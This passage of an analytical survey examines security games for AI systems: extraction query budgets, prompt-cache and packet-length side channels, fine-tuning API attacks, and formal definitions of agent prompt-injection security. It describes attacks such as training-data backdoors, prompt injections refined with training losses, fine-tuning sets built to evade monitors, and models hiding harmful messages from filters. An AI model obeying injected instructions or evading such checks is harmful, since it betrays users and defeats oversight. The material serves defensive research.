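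In the extraction game, this attacker wins on task accuracy. The baseline can be high, because a student that starts as a good open model may already do well without the teacher's answers. Carlini and colleagues left open whether stealing exact parameters adds any danger beyond what distillation already allows.

The queries may look ordinary. OpenAI's reference page includes an option to store replies for the company's own distillation product, so the same requests can be either a paid service or a breach of contract, and a list of oracles doesn't show which.

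That leaves the query budget as the main limit on this attacker, and a per-account limit is weak. Suppose a provider allows each account 10,000 queries a day and an attacker wants 10 million replies within 30 days. The attacker needs 34 accounts, each collecting up to 300,000 replies. Halving the quota raises that to 67 accounts, but also halves every honest customer's allowance. A per-account budget on a single oracle is weak for the same reason. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a developer reports that after three calls, Google's API refused further requests with log-probabilities that day, so ten accounts with the same limit would get 30 calls.

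Carlini and colleagues discuss another defence, a limit on the number of biased queries about any one prompt. With a limit of 400 queries and five logits in each reply, an attacker learns at most 2,000 logits per prompt, too few to measure a hidden dimension above 2,000. But an attacker with two accounts can measure a different 2,000 tokens with each. This is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. To prevent it, the provider would have to keep a shared record of all customers' prompts, which creates a serious privacy risk. Even a shared record wouldn't stop distillation, because the attacker has no reason to send the same prompt twice.

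A provider can instead try to recognize accounts controlled by the same attacker. OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable identifier for each of their users, so that it can detect people who violate its policies. This helps against a dishonest user of an honest developer's application, but a developer who is collecting training data can invent the identifiers. Carlini and colleagues also considered detecting suspicious query patterns, but noted that attackers had often evaded earlier systems of this kind.

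A game can include the extra accounts by giving the adversary a budget of money instead of queries and charging it for each account and each query. If an account costs $5 to open and a query costs a tenth of a cent, the 10 million replies cost $10,000 and the 34 accounts add only $170. Accounts would have to cost far more before the quota mattered much to the attacker.

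## Response times and shared caches

In their attack on OpenAI's models, Carlini and colleagues assumed a "perfect oracle", which leaks nothing beyond its answers. The attack works without this assumption, since an attacker can ignore extra information. The assumption matters more to anyone who wants to prove that an API is safe, because a real server's response time can depend on what other customers have just asked.

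### Why some prompts get faster replies

A language model has to process the whole prompt before it can produce the first token of its reply. In a decoder-only transformer, the design behind almost all chat models, the calculation for each token uses only that token and the ones before it. A server can therefore save its work on one prompt and reuse it for any later prompt that begins with the same tokens, which is called prompt caching. If two prompts share their first 4,000 tokens and then differ for 100, the server processes 4,100 tokens for the first and only 100 for the second. The shared opening has to match exactly, so if the first word is different, the server can't reuse any of the saved work.

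Caching saves so much computation that OpenAI charges 90% less for cached input on its GPT-5 models (Fahey, 2026, *CacheProbe*). A prompt that matches saved work (a cache hit) usually gets its first token back sooner than one that doesn't (a miss). If customers share a cache, a fast reply to a prompt you have never sent suggests that someone else recently sent one with the same opening.

### An audit of 17 providers

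Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested which companies shared caches between customers. They played both victim and attacker, and compared two procedures:

- To produce a miss, the attacker sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters and measures the time to the first token.
- To try to produce a hit, the victim sends a random prompt between one and 25 times. The attacker then sends a prompt with the same first 95% and measures the time.

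The null hypothesis was that both procedures give the same distribution of times, as they would without caching. Gu and colleagues collected 250 times from each procedure and applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 60% of the times from the second procedure are below 50 milliseconds but only 10% from the first are, the gap is at least 50 percentage points. They reported caching only if a gap at least as large as the one they observed would occur less than once in 100 million tests without caching. One test cost at most about $8 on the chat models.

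The researchers first used one account as both victim and attacker, then two users in the same organization, then two unconnected users. In September and October 2024, they found caching at eight of 17 providers. Seven shared a cache among all customers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. Anthropic shared its cache only within an organization, as its documentation said. OpenAI also limited sharing to an organization for GPT-4o mini, but it shared a cache among all customers for text-embedding-3-small, a model that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers.

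The test can miss a cache. DeepSeek's replies included the number of cached tokens, so it was caching, but Gu and colleagues found no difference in its response times.

Timing also revealed an unpublished detail of OpenAI's embedding model: it is decoder-only, assuming it is a transformer. The model got cache hits on prompts with the same opening and different endings. An encoder, the other common design for such models, couldn't get these hits, because its calculation for every token uses the whole prompt, so a different ending makes all the saved work useless.

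An attacker could sometimes have recognized cache hits from the answers alone, without measuring response times. In one series of 25 identical requests to this model, six replies took 32 to 39 milliseconds and the rest took at least 76. The six fast replies contained slightly different numbers from the usual answer, perhaps because the server stored cached values less precisely.

Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model's cache before the paper came out.

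### Testing guesses about another customer's prompt

A cache hit confirms that someone sent an opening the attacker already knows. This can be enough to show that a company uses instructions that someone claims to have leaked. To learn unknown text, the attacker has to guess how a known opening continues and see which guess matches more of the cache. If a secret consists of eight words with 1,000 possibilities each, there are 10²⁴ possible secrets, but testing one word at a time takes at most 8,000 guesses.

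Gu and colleagues couldn't get this to work on real services. One additional cached token hardly changed the response time, and a single wrong guess made the later guesses useless. Repeating a measurement didn't help much either, because the attacker's own request puts the guess in the cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) describes an earlier attack by Song and colleagues as the first of its kind, but Gu and colleagues doubted that it was a realistic threat. It ran on a local simulation and needed over 200 measurements per token.

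Attackers do much better on a server that researchers control. Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, ran three published attacks against three models and measured how often each recovered its target:

| Attack | Signal | 1.8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EarlyBird (one token) | Response time | 6.2% | 33.4% | 92.4% |
| InputSnatch (a name and a medical condition) | Response time | 0% | 34.2% | 59.4% |
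| OptiLeak (one token) | Order of replies to a batch of requests | 67.6% | 81.8% | 68.8% |

Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so a cache hit saves more time. Gu and colleagues saw no clear effect of model size when they tested a commercial service, but they were detecting much longer matches. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) lists model size, the length of the shared opening, server load and hardware among the factors that matter.

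Some APIs make timing unnecessary because they report how many input tokens came from the cache. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) used this number to recover eight consecutive secret words from a prompt they had planted on a commercial service. Each word was one of four known candidates, so there were only 65,536 possible sequences. The experiment took 258 requests, about half of them for a control run without a victim. They estimate that the experiment would take 98,370 requests with 2,048 candidates per word. They found no commercial service stable enough for recovering arbitrary text.

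### The lengths of encrypted replies

Someone who can watch a victim's network traffic can learn something about a chatbot's replies without an account with the provider. Chatbots usually encrypt and send each token as soon as they produce it, and the encryption hides the token but not its length. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found this leak in 11 of the 16 services they examined (*What Was Your Prompt?*, 2024).

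The reply "I need more details about your rash." produces the lengths 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word. So does "I want some privacy after your talk." Lengths alone can't distinguish the two, but an assistant is much more likely to write the first. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into sentences, using public examples of GPT-4's replies. The model worked best on the openings of replies, where assistants use many stock phrases.

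They report in their abstract that they accurately reconstructed 29% of responses and inferred the topic of 55%. In the detailed results, these figures are for the first segment of each response, roughly its first sentence. For whole responses, they were 5.5% and 38%. The test for a correct topic was also generous. It counted a reconstruction about foods for weight loss and inflammation as a success when the real sentence was about foods for mental focus and productivity.

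In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tried only to recognize a conversation's topic, using the sizes and timing of packets from 28 models. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 models, they project that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the money laundering conversations without false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic. They tested no other sensitive topic, so the results may not carry over to topics that are harder to tell apart.

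### A game with a clock and a victim

The extraction game has no other customers, so it can't describe any of these attacks. To include them, the challenger has to play a victim:

1. The challenger starts the service with an empty cache. The adversary chooses two prompts of equal length, p₀ and p₁.
2. The challenger tosses a fair coin for a hidden bit b and, as the victim, sends p₀ if b = 0 or p₁ if b = 1.
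3. The adversary sends prompts of its own. The oracle returns an answer and a time, and adds each prompt to the cache.
4. The adversary guesses b.

With a perfect oracle, the replies don't depend on b, so the advantage is 0. If the adversary has a clock, it can send p₀ and guess b = 0 if the reply is fast. If 80% of hits and 10% of misses are fast, its advantage is 0.7. It can send p₁ for more evidence, but sending p₀ again is useless because the first query cached p₀. A game whose oracle had no memory would exaggerate the danger, because the adversary could repeat the measurement until the noise averaged out.

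The challenger must also simulate the load on the server and decide how long prompts stay in the cache, and both choices affect the result. Yan and Zhang ran most of their attacks with one request in progress at a time, which makes the timing signal clearer than it would be on a busy server.

In a game that models an eavesdropper, the challenger gives the adversary the sizes and times of the packets in the victim's reply, so the adversary needs no queries. Zhou and colleagues class both eavesdroppers and customers who time a shared server as side-channel observers, separate from query-only users.

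Cryptographers can write such games in a general form by giving the adversary a leakage oracle in addition to its ordinary oracles. The leakage oracle returns L(s), where s is the system's secret internal state and L is a function that describes the leak, such as the running time. A limit on the total leakage can then support a proof. For example, if no adversary can find a key with probability above 2⁻¹²⁸ without the leak, one that receives 20 leaked bits can succeed with probability at most 2⁻¹⁰⁸, because an adversary without those bits could guess them all correctly with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

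This argument is much more reassuring for long random keys than for prompts. The eight words that Sun and colleagues recovered had only 16 bits of uncertainty, so a 20-bit leak could reveal them completely.

Gu and colleagues cite timing attacks on the encryption standard AES as a precedent, including one that Bernstein published in 2005. Fast AES software looked up values in tables at positions that depended on the secret key. The processor reads recently used parts of memory faster, so the encryption time depended on the key too. In a game without a leakage oracle, the attacker can't distinguish this software from a version that always takes the same time, because both produce the same ciphertexts.

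### Guarantees that cover only the model

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) describes leaks from the system around a model. Weiss and colleagues cite it for side channels that reveal information about training data, including through membership inference. The definition of differential privacy shows how an extra component can undo a guarantee that holds for training alone.

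Developers often remove near-duplicates from their data before training. Suppose the training algorithm satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1, so an attacker's advantage is at most 0.05. Suppose also that the data contains 100 records that each resemble a target record z closely enough to count as its duplicates, but don't resemble one another. If the software discards every record that has a duplicate, adding z removes all 100. The two possible training sets then differ by 100 records instead of one, which weakens the guarantee to ε = 100 × 0.1 = 10 and allows an advantage of more than 0.999. The proof about training is still correct, but it no longer limits what an attacker can learn about z.

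An output filter that blocks any text found in the training data can be even worse. An attacker asks the model to repeat a sentence, and if the filter blocks the reply, the sentence was in the training data. This works even if the model learned nothing from that sentence, because the filter checks the data directly.

Fahey found a similar failure in OpenRouter, a commercial relay that offers many companies' models through one account. OpenRouter forwards its customers' requests under its own credentials, so each provider sees a single customer. OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks kept different customers' caches separate when Fahey used their APIs directly, but Fahey detected sharing between accounts at all three through OpenRouter. At OpenAI, only 4.8% of requests got a cache hit. The sharing disappeared when customers supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked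 to see the code, but Fahey heard nothing more after granting access.

Sun and colleagues later found cache reads across accounts for 12 of 28 popular models on OpenRouter. One model tested negative, and the other 15 gave inconclusive results or were not tested.

### What defences cost

Providers can prevent eavesdropping most easily by sending the whole reply at once, but then users have to wait for it. They can also add random padding, send several tokens together or insert dummy packets. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, each of these three measures made their attack less effective, but none stopped it. Weiss and colleagues' results also suggest that sending tokens together helps. Their method got the topic of the first segment right for 53% of replies from OpenAI's GPT marketplace, but only 18% from its API, which sent tokens in pairs.

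The obvious defence is to give each customer a separate cache, but this now seems likely to lose more of the benefit of caching than Gu and colleagues expected. They reasoned that different users rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor, however, put thousands of tokens of public instructions before the user's own text. When Sun and colleagues simulated this kind of traffic, fully separate caches cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as a shared one. Sharing only the public instructions raised the cost by just 1.7% to 2.5%, but this defence depends on the operator never marking private text as public.

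Relays may not be able to get enough separate caches. As of August 2026, OpenAI separated caches by organization and didn't let customers create additional organizations themselves. Anthropic separated caches by workspace on its own API and allowed at most 100 workspaces per organization.

Yan and Zhang found that separate caches increased the median time to the first token by 44% to 46% on their largest model. Their system, Mirage, keeps the shared cache and hides cache hits by delaying replies so that they look like misses. It starts doing this only when a user tries a second continuation of the same sensitive opening soon after the first. In their tests, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds, and requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Mirage reduced the success rate of all three attacks to 0.4% or less.

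Each user therefore gets one undelayed guess per sensitive opening. Mirage treats anonymous visitors as one user but keeps a separate count for each authenticated account, so an attacker who creates 100 accounts might get 100 such guesses.

Yan and Zhang also prove a lower bound on the number of guesses an attacker needs. If the secret has H bits of uncertainty and each delayed reply leaks at most δ bits, recovering it reliably takes at least 1 + (H − 1)/δ guesses. For a 40-bit secret and their estimated δ of 0.06, that is about 650 guesses. However, they based this estimate on how well one classifier could tell delayed hits from real misses. As with an audit of differential privacy, a better classifier might find a larger leak, which would lower the bound.

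### Leaks that nobody listed

A game covers only the leaks its author thought of, which is a serious objection given the history of these attacks. Mirage delays each reply, but the order of replies to a batch of requests still revealed cache hits, so Yan and Zhang had to add a step that shuffles the replies. Their threat model also excludes leaks through token counts, so Mirage wouldn't protect a service that reports the number of cached tokens.

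The usual reply is that an explicit oracle at least lets readers see what its author assumed. Carlini and colleagues' definition clearly excludes timing, whereas the word "black-box" leaves this open. Similarly, the indistinguishability game requires messages of equal length, so readers can see that it doesn't cover leaks through message length. But stating an assumption helps only if someone checks it against the product. The equal-length rule was decades old when chatbots began sending replies token by token, and Weiss and colleagues were still able to exploit the length leak.

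Sun and colleagues define strict isolation as requiring everything the attacker can see, including prices, error messages and later replies, to be independent of other customers' cache history, so they don't have to list possible leaks. Under strict isolation, every adversary in the game above would have an advantage of 0. Separate caches come much closer to this standard than delays do. If a victim's prompt never enters the attacker's cache, it can't affect the attacker's cache hits, whether those show up in response times, token counts, the order of replies or the last digits of an embedding. Delays hide only the signals their designer knew about, which is a reason to pay more for separate caches. Customers with separate caches may still share processors and quotas, which Sun and colleagues note would need their own protection.

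## A single security game for training, fine-tuning and agents

Each game so far describes one kind of attack. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) tried to write a single game for attacks on training, fine-tuning and the finished system. They also wanted it to cover agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email client. With a shared definition, designers could compare defences and prove that a system is secure if its parts are.

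### Acceptable answers and the baseline

In this definition, an AI system learns in several rounds and then answers prompts. In each round, one algorithm collects a corpus of training data and another updates the model on it. For a chatbot, the rounds might be pre-training on web text, fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. The inference step takes a prompt and a context and returns a result. The context is whatever the application adds to the prompt, such as a system prompt, retrieved documents or a tool's output. An agent's result is a program, which the application runs.

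A predicate φ decides whether a result is acceptable, meaning correct, useful and harmless, for its prompt and context. The system is p-complete if its result is acceptable with probability at least p, for every efficient way of choosing the prompt and context without access to the model.

The adversary wins by getting an unacceptable result, so the game has no hidden bit. The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning minus (1 − p), the failure rate that p-completeness already allows. If a system is 0.95-complete and an adversary gets unacceptable results 20% of the time, the advantage is 0.15.

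This baseline covers every efficient way of choosing a prompt, including copying a published jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training. If the jailbreak works 60% of the time, p can be at most 0.4, and with p = 0.4 an attacker who uses the jailbreak has no advantage. The advantage therefore measures only what an attacker gains from access to the model or its training data. It also can't exceed p, so a system that never gives an acceptable answer counts as perfectly secure. A security claim in this framework means little without a value of p.

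### The game step by step

Four flags describe what the adversary may do: see the model, inject training data, inject context, and query the model as a black box. The first two apply to individual rounds, so an adversary might be able to tamper with pre-training but not with fine-tuning.

1. The challenger starts with an empty model, and the adversary with an empty memory.
2. In each round, the challenger collects an honest corpus. If the adversary may see the model from the previous round, it receives the whole model. Otherwise it receives nothing.
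3. The adversary proposes its own corpus. The challenger trains on it if the adversary may inject data in this round, and on the honest corpus if not.
4. After the last round, the adversary receives the final model if it has permission to see it. With the black-box flag, it also gets an oracle that answers any prompt and context.
5. The adversary chooses a final prompt and context. If it may not inject context, the challenger replaces the context with an empty one.
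6. The challenger runs the model on them.
7. The adversary loses if φ accepts the result, or if a second predicate, ψ, finds that the attack was trivial. Otherwise it wins.

ψ excludes trivial wins, as the ban on decrypting the challenge does in the encryption game. For example, an adversary might train the model to say that elephants can fly and then ask it whether they can. If the adversary can't change the training data, ψ is always false. Otherwise it depends on how the adversary changed each corpus and on the final prompt, context and result.

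Villa and colleagues give no rule for ψ, and it's hard to see what the rule would be. In their example of a backdoor, an attacker replaces recipes for a Swiss dish on many websites with bomb-making instructions, which the model later gives to anyone who asks for the recipe. The model repeats what the attacker taught it, as in the elephant example, but this case is supposed to count as a real attack. In the encryption game, by contrast, the challenger only has to compare two ciphertexts.

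Nobody can compute φ either, as the paper acknowledges, so the challenger can't carry out step 7. This means researchers can't estimate an adversary's advantage by playing the game many times, the way auditors of differential privacy do. Proofs are still possible, because a reduction has to run the adversary but doesn't have to compute φ.

The flags also fit some attackers better than others:

| Attacker | Flags | Mismatch |
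|---|---|---|
| Thief who runs a stolen copy | See the final model, inject context | None |
| Author of a few poisoned web pages | Inject data in the first round | The game lets it replace the whole corpus |
| Author of a web page that an agent reads | Inject context | The game also lets it write the user's prompt |
| Chatbot user | Black box | The application's system prompt disappears in step 5 |
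| Fine-tuning customer | Inject data in the last round, black box | No queries before training, and no training losses |

The black-box oracle doesn't limit the number of queries. It returns only the generated tokens, so it doesn't cover an API that also returns log-probabilities. Villa and colleagues say their games do not model grey-box attackers, who see part of a model's internals, although their overview of attacks lists grey-box versions of jailbreaks and other attacks.

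Some attacks don't fit this game because the adversary wants something other than a bad answer. In membership inference, every answer the adversary collects may be acceptable, so it can't win however much it learns. The paper uses the differential privacy game for that attack instead. Model extraction doesn't fit either, because the adversary wants a copy of the model.

### Combining a generator with a filter

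The paper's main theorem is about systems in which a "creative" model proposes an answer and a "boring" model accepts or rejects it. The user receives the answer if the boring model accepts it and an empty reply if not. According to the theorem, the creative model only has to be helpful and the boring model only has to recognize harmful answers for the system to give answers that are both helpful and harmless.

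The proof adds the failure probabilities of the two parts. If each part is 0.99-complete, the whole is at least 0.98-complete. If no attacker has an advantage above 0.02 against either part, each part fails at most 3% of the time under attack, and the whole at most 6%.

But the system can fail even when both parts work correctly. Suppose someone asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest, and the creative model suggests a method that works but would poison the neighbours. The creative model has met its requirement because the suggestion is helpful, and the filter is right to reject it, but the user gets an unhelpful empty reply. If the creative model's answers are always helpful but 30% of them are harmful, and the filter never makes a mistake, the theorem gives a completeness of 1 when the true figure is 0.7.

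Counting every empty reply as acceptable would repair the proof, but then a system that refused every request would count as perfectly complete. The argument does work for the narrower goal of never giving a harmful answer, since an empty reply is harmless.

The theorem also assumes that a good filter exists. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in 2025, under cryptographic assumptions, that a malicious model can hide harmful messages in answers that an efficient filter can't distinguish from ordinary ones. Villa and colleagues reply that such a model would violate their completeness requirement. Their reply is consistent, but nobody can compute φ, so it doesn't help a company find out whether its model meets the requirement.

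### Does privacy make a classifier useless?

The paper also claims to prove that existing ways of keeping training data confidential conflict with usefulness. It considers the distinguishing game behind differential privacy and a classifier that tells cats from dogs:

1. Train the classifier on n correctly labelled pictures, and let a be the probability that it labels a new picture correctly.
2. Swap the labels one picture at a time, so that cats become dogs and dogs become cats. After n swaps, the classifier should be right only with probability 1 − a, as long as the training algorithm treats the two names alike.
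3. If no adversary in the distinguishing game has an advantage above A, each swap changes the probability of a correct label by at most A. The n swaps together change it by at most nA.

The total change is 2a − 1, so the accuracy a is at most 1/2 + nA/2. Cryptographers usually want A to be negligible, in which case the classifier is hardly better than random guessing.

The algebra is right, but developers who use differential privacy in machine learning don't aim for a negligible A. Villa and colleagues don't specify a value of ε, and their data set is an idealized collection of all possible cat and dog pictures. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, the upper bound on accuracy falls below 100% only if A is less than 1/50,000, which requires an ε of about 0.00004. Developers typically use an ε between 1 and 8. At ε = 1, A can be as high as 0.46, which makes the bound more than a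 million percent.

Results from real classifiers confirm that the bound is irrelevant at these settings. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports that DP-SGD, the standard private training method, reached 56.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The paper's own method reached 82.96%, but it protects the images and not their labels. DP-SGD is the fairer comparison because the proof works by swapping labels.

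A private classifier can learn because the guarantee limits the influence of any single record but not the combined influence of all records, as in the earlier example of the noisy totals.

The proof also assumes that the model is trained from scratch. A developer can instead pre-train on public images and use private data only for fine-tuning. The classifier may then be accurate even if the private records have very little influence on it. In *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*, Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) propose tests with and without such additional data, and they keep a public leaderboard. The noise does lower accuracy, but researchers can measure this effect and reduce it.

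Villa and colleagues recommend protecting only confidential records, by removing them before training, treating them differently during training, or having φ reject answers that reveal them. All three methods require someone to identify what is confidential, which Villa and colleagues acknowledge is another hard classification problem.

### Fine-tuning endpoints

Fine-tuning customers are a good test of the flags because they can change a model without seeing its parameters. The game handles the basic arrangement well, since it lets a customer inject data in the last round and then query the fine-tuned copy as a black box. It can also represent a thief who sees the final model without being able to inject data.

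Some endpoints also return training losses, which tell developers how well the training is going. *Fun-tuning* (Labunets, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can use these losses to improve prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in content that a model reads. The losses approximated the log-probabilities that several companies had restricted or removed from their ordinary APIs. The attacks succeeded between 65% and 82% of the time on Google's Gemini models.

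The four flags can't express this access because the game's learning step produces only a model. An adversary who can't see the model learns nothing during training, while one who can see it could calculate any loss without help. Labunets and colleagues describe their access as grey-box, the category the game leaves out.

Real customers can also query the original model before uploading anything, then choose each new upload based on earlier results. In the game, the attacker gets access to the oracle only after the last round.

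The game also has only one model, which changes whenever the adversary injects data. In the attack on Gemini, the adversary used the fine-tuned copy only to take measurements, and the target was the ordinary model that other people's applications use.

All three problems would go away if the challenger offered a separate fine-tuning oracle throughout the game. The oracle would take a data set and training settings, train a copy of the model, return the losses and provide query access to the copy, leaving the original unchanged. The definition could then state which settings the customer may choose. Google restricted some of these settings in April 2025, after Labunets and colleagues reported the attack. That restriction would not change any of the game's flags, just as OpenAI's change to logit bias did not change the usual labels.

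Many providers screen uploaded fine-tuning data for harmful examples. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025), Davies, Winsor and colleagues showed that checking examples one at a time can't prevent misuse, because a data set can teach a model to give harmful information even if every example looks harmless. They evaded OpenAI's checks and a stronger monitor of their own that had caught earlier attacks.

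This result is a problem for φ and ψ as well. φ evaluates one prompt, context and result at a time, and each answer in the attack by Davies and colleagues looked acceptable, so the attacker would lose the game despite getting the harmful information. ψ can examine the training data, but it would have to assess the data set as a whole. Davies and colleagues tested the model on questions they had left out of the upload, so its answers contained knowledge that the attacker hadn't supplied. That should count as a win, whereas retrieving an uploaded answer should not.

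*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes a broader check, in which an AI agent inspects the whole data set, queries the model before and after fine-tuning, and gives the job a risk score. The defender therefore also has a list of oracles, and comparing the two models may reveal something that no single training example does.

### Oracles that judge an agent

In research on agents, "oracle" can mean almost the opposite of an attacker's interface. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, define five oracle functions that an ideal defender would use to judge an agent's next action:

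- which inputs acted as instructions for the action
- where each of those inputs came from
- what the user's objective is
- whether the agent's steps so far serve that objective
- whether the next action serves it

An attacker's oracle corresponds to something a product offers, and removing it weakens the attacker. Defenders would like to have an ideal judge, but it may be impossible to build. Siu and colleagues compare their functions to the ideal functionalities of cryptography, which specify what a perfect system would do. φ is an ideal judge, although Villa and colleagues use the name "AIOracle" for the AI system itself.

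Siu and colleagues call an action secure if it meets four conditions:

1. The user's objective is allowed, and the agent's steps so far serve it.
2. The action serves the objective.
3. Every instruction behind the action came from an authenticated source, or the action serves the objective.
4. Information flows only to places that may receive it.

The third condition adds nothing, because any action that meets the second condition also meets the third. This contradicts one of the paper's examples, in which a cooking assistant is ordering ingredients, finds an instruction on a recipe website to pay with a particular card, and obeys it. Siu and colleagues say this is a violation even though the purchase serves the user's objective. Under their formal definition, the purchase meets the third condition, so that condition can't be used to classify it as a violation.

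The paper's classification of defences is more useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, two defences that roughly check whether inputs or tool calls fit the task reduced successful attacks by 86% and 88%. Defences that mark untrusted text or repeat the user's prompt reduced them by at most 28%. But the defence with the 86% reduction also lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%, so an imperfect check can make an agent much less useful.

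*AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) avoids needing a judge by planting exact markers. In one of its games, the agent's context contains another customer's secret code, and the attacker wins if the code appears in the reply. Advantage is the rate at which the marker appears in attacked runs minus the rate in matched runs without an attack. If the marker appears in 12% of attacked runs and 2% of the others, the advantage is 0.10. A positive advantage proves the agent is insecure, but an advantage of zero doesn't prove it's secure, because the agent might paraphrase the secret.

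They also distinguish defences that remove a marker before the model sees it from those that only add a warning to the prompt. A model that never sees the marker can reveal it only by generating the same string independently, while with a warning, whether the model reveals the marker depends on how it responds to that warning.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) replaces the judge with a comparison to a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same safeguards but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the reference agent could also leak.

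Suppose Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. An attacker who tricks it into sending the calendar gains nothing, since an ordinary meeting request would have worked. If the attacker also gets a password reset code, the assistant is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send one.

Dongol defines attackers by what they observe. In one example, Alice approves the exact text of a reply, and a hidden instruction tells the agent to send her private data instead. The safeguard blocks the injected message unless her data matches the approved text, in which case the same reply goes out one step early. An attacker who sees only messages learns nothing, but one who also sees the timing learns whether her data matches the approved text.

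A computer has checked the proofs, including one for a simple defence: when the agent first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool that a hidden instruction could call. This defence is secure for any plan if each instruction triggers a single call and the model obeys at times fixed in advance. Dongol calls the schedule of those times an "oracle", a third meaning of the word. But an agent that has to answer the emails it reads could no longer answer them. Blocking every action is also secure by this definition, so usefulness needs a separate test, as in Villa and colleagues' game.

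The comparison can also miss a serious leak. Suppose the reference agent tells anyone who guesses a PIN whether the guess is right, and a hidden instruction makes the real agent reveal the PIN outright. An attacker could tell any two PINs apart by guessing one of them to the reference agent, so under the basic definition the real agent leaks nothing new. Dongol gives a stricter version that detects this leak because the guess can't depend on the PIN. Both versions require a plan fixed before the agent reads untrusted content, which excludes agents whose model chooses each call as it runs.

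### Restricted records as attribute inference

Fazlija, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models*, use "oracle" in the cryptographic sense. They consider a company assistant that can look up employee records but must not show them to everyone:

1. The challenger trains a language model and picks an employee from the company's records.
2. It tosses a fair coin to decide whether to leave the employee's salary in the records or delete it.
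3. The adversary receives the employee's non-sensitive details, such as job title, and an oracle. For each question, the oracle retrieves documents, has the model write an answer, and passes it through a guard that enforces the adversary's access rights.
4. The adversary wins if it names the salary.

The adversary's advantage is 0 if it does no better than blind guessing and 1 if it is always right. Fazlija and colleagues relate this game to attribute inference, where the adversary sees the answers without the guard. That adversary can do at least as well as the one in this game, because it could apply the guard's rules itself.

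The paper then gives two bounds that contradict each other. Suppose there are ten salary bands, and knowing someone's job title is enough to guess the right one 40% of the time. By the lower bound, the adversary has an advantage of at least (0.4 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 0.33, whatever the assistant does. But by the upper bound, the advantage is at most 0.05 if the model's training satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.1 and a negligible δ.

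The contradiction comes from using two baselines. Fazlija and colleagues borrow one definition of attribute inference from earlier work. It subtracts the attacker's success on people outside the training data, which removes whatever the job title reveals by itself. Their own definition subtracts only the success rate of blind guessing.

The upper bound also doesn't cover the salary, because differential privacy protects only training records and the salary is in a document that the model receives with the question. A model that never trained on any employee's data satisfies the guarantee perfectly for those records, but without a working guard it could still reveal the salary.

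The assistant's security therefore depends on the guard. In the experiments, the language model has to enforce the access rules itself. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model raised its share of correct responses from 55% to 77% over 10,500 questions. On requests where the user lied to obtain restricted data, the share rose from 1% to only 34%. The model's score on a general reasoning benchmark fell from 77% to 68%. Checking access rights before retrieval would be safer because, as Alpay and Alpay note, a model that never receives the salary can only guess it.

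## Oracle specifications compared with white-box, grey-box and black-box labels

An employee who questions the salary assistant has black-box access both when the company checks access rights before retrieval and when it leaves the checking to the model, although the first design is safer. Labels this broad could still be useful if researchers agreed on what they meant, but "grey-box" has at least six meanings in papers from 2025 and 2026.

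### What "grey-box" means

*Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a customer can get better results from an image classifier behind an API on unusual pictures, such as blurred ones. It defines grey-box access in two ways. In the main text, the term means that "internal tokens or features" are accessible. In the appendix, it also covers methods that need "raw logits", while a black-box customer sees the probability of every class.

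The difference between logits and probabilities is smaller than these labels suggest. A log-probability is a logit minus a number shared by every class, so a customer who sees all the probabilities at full precision lacks only that number. Probabilities are enough for temperature scaling, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of a method that needs logits. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant, making the model more or less confident. In the earlier example with a cat, a dog and a fox, halving the logits changes the probabilities from 67, 24 and 9 percent to about 51, 31 and 19. Taking the square roots of the original probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result.

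*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (Huang, Yadav and colleagues, 2025) uses "grey-box" to describe what the attacker knows. The attacker wants to learn a fact about a fine-tuning data set, such as the share of female patients in a collection of medical chats. Black-box and grey-box attackers send the same queries and receive the same kind of text. The grey-box attacker also has "knowledge of the fine-tuning procedure", knows the size of the data set, and has similar data for training its own models.

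This knowledge helped most when the model had learned to write only the doctor's answers and the patient's message revealed the property. The grey-box attacker could then learn from its own models which words become more common as the share of women rises. When the model had learned both sides of the conversation, a black-box attacker could do very well by generating many conversations and counting how many showed the property.

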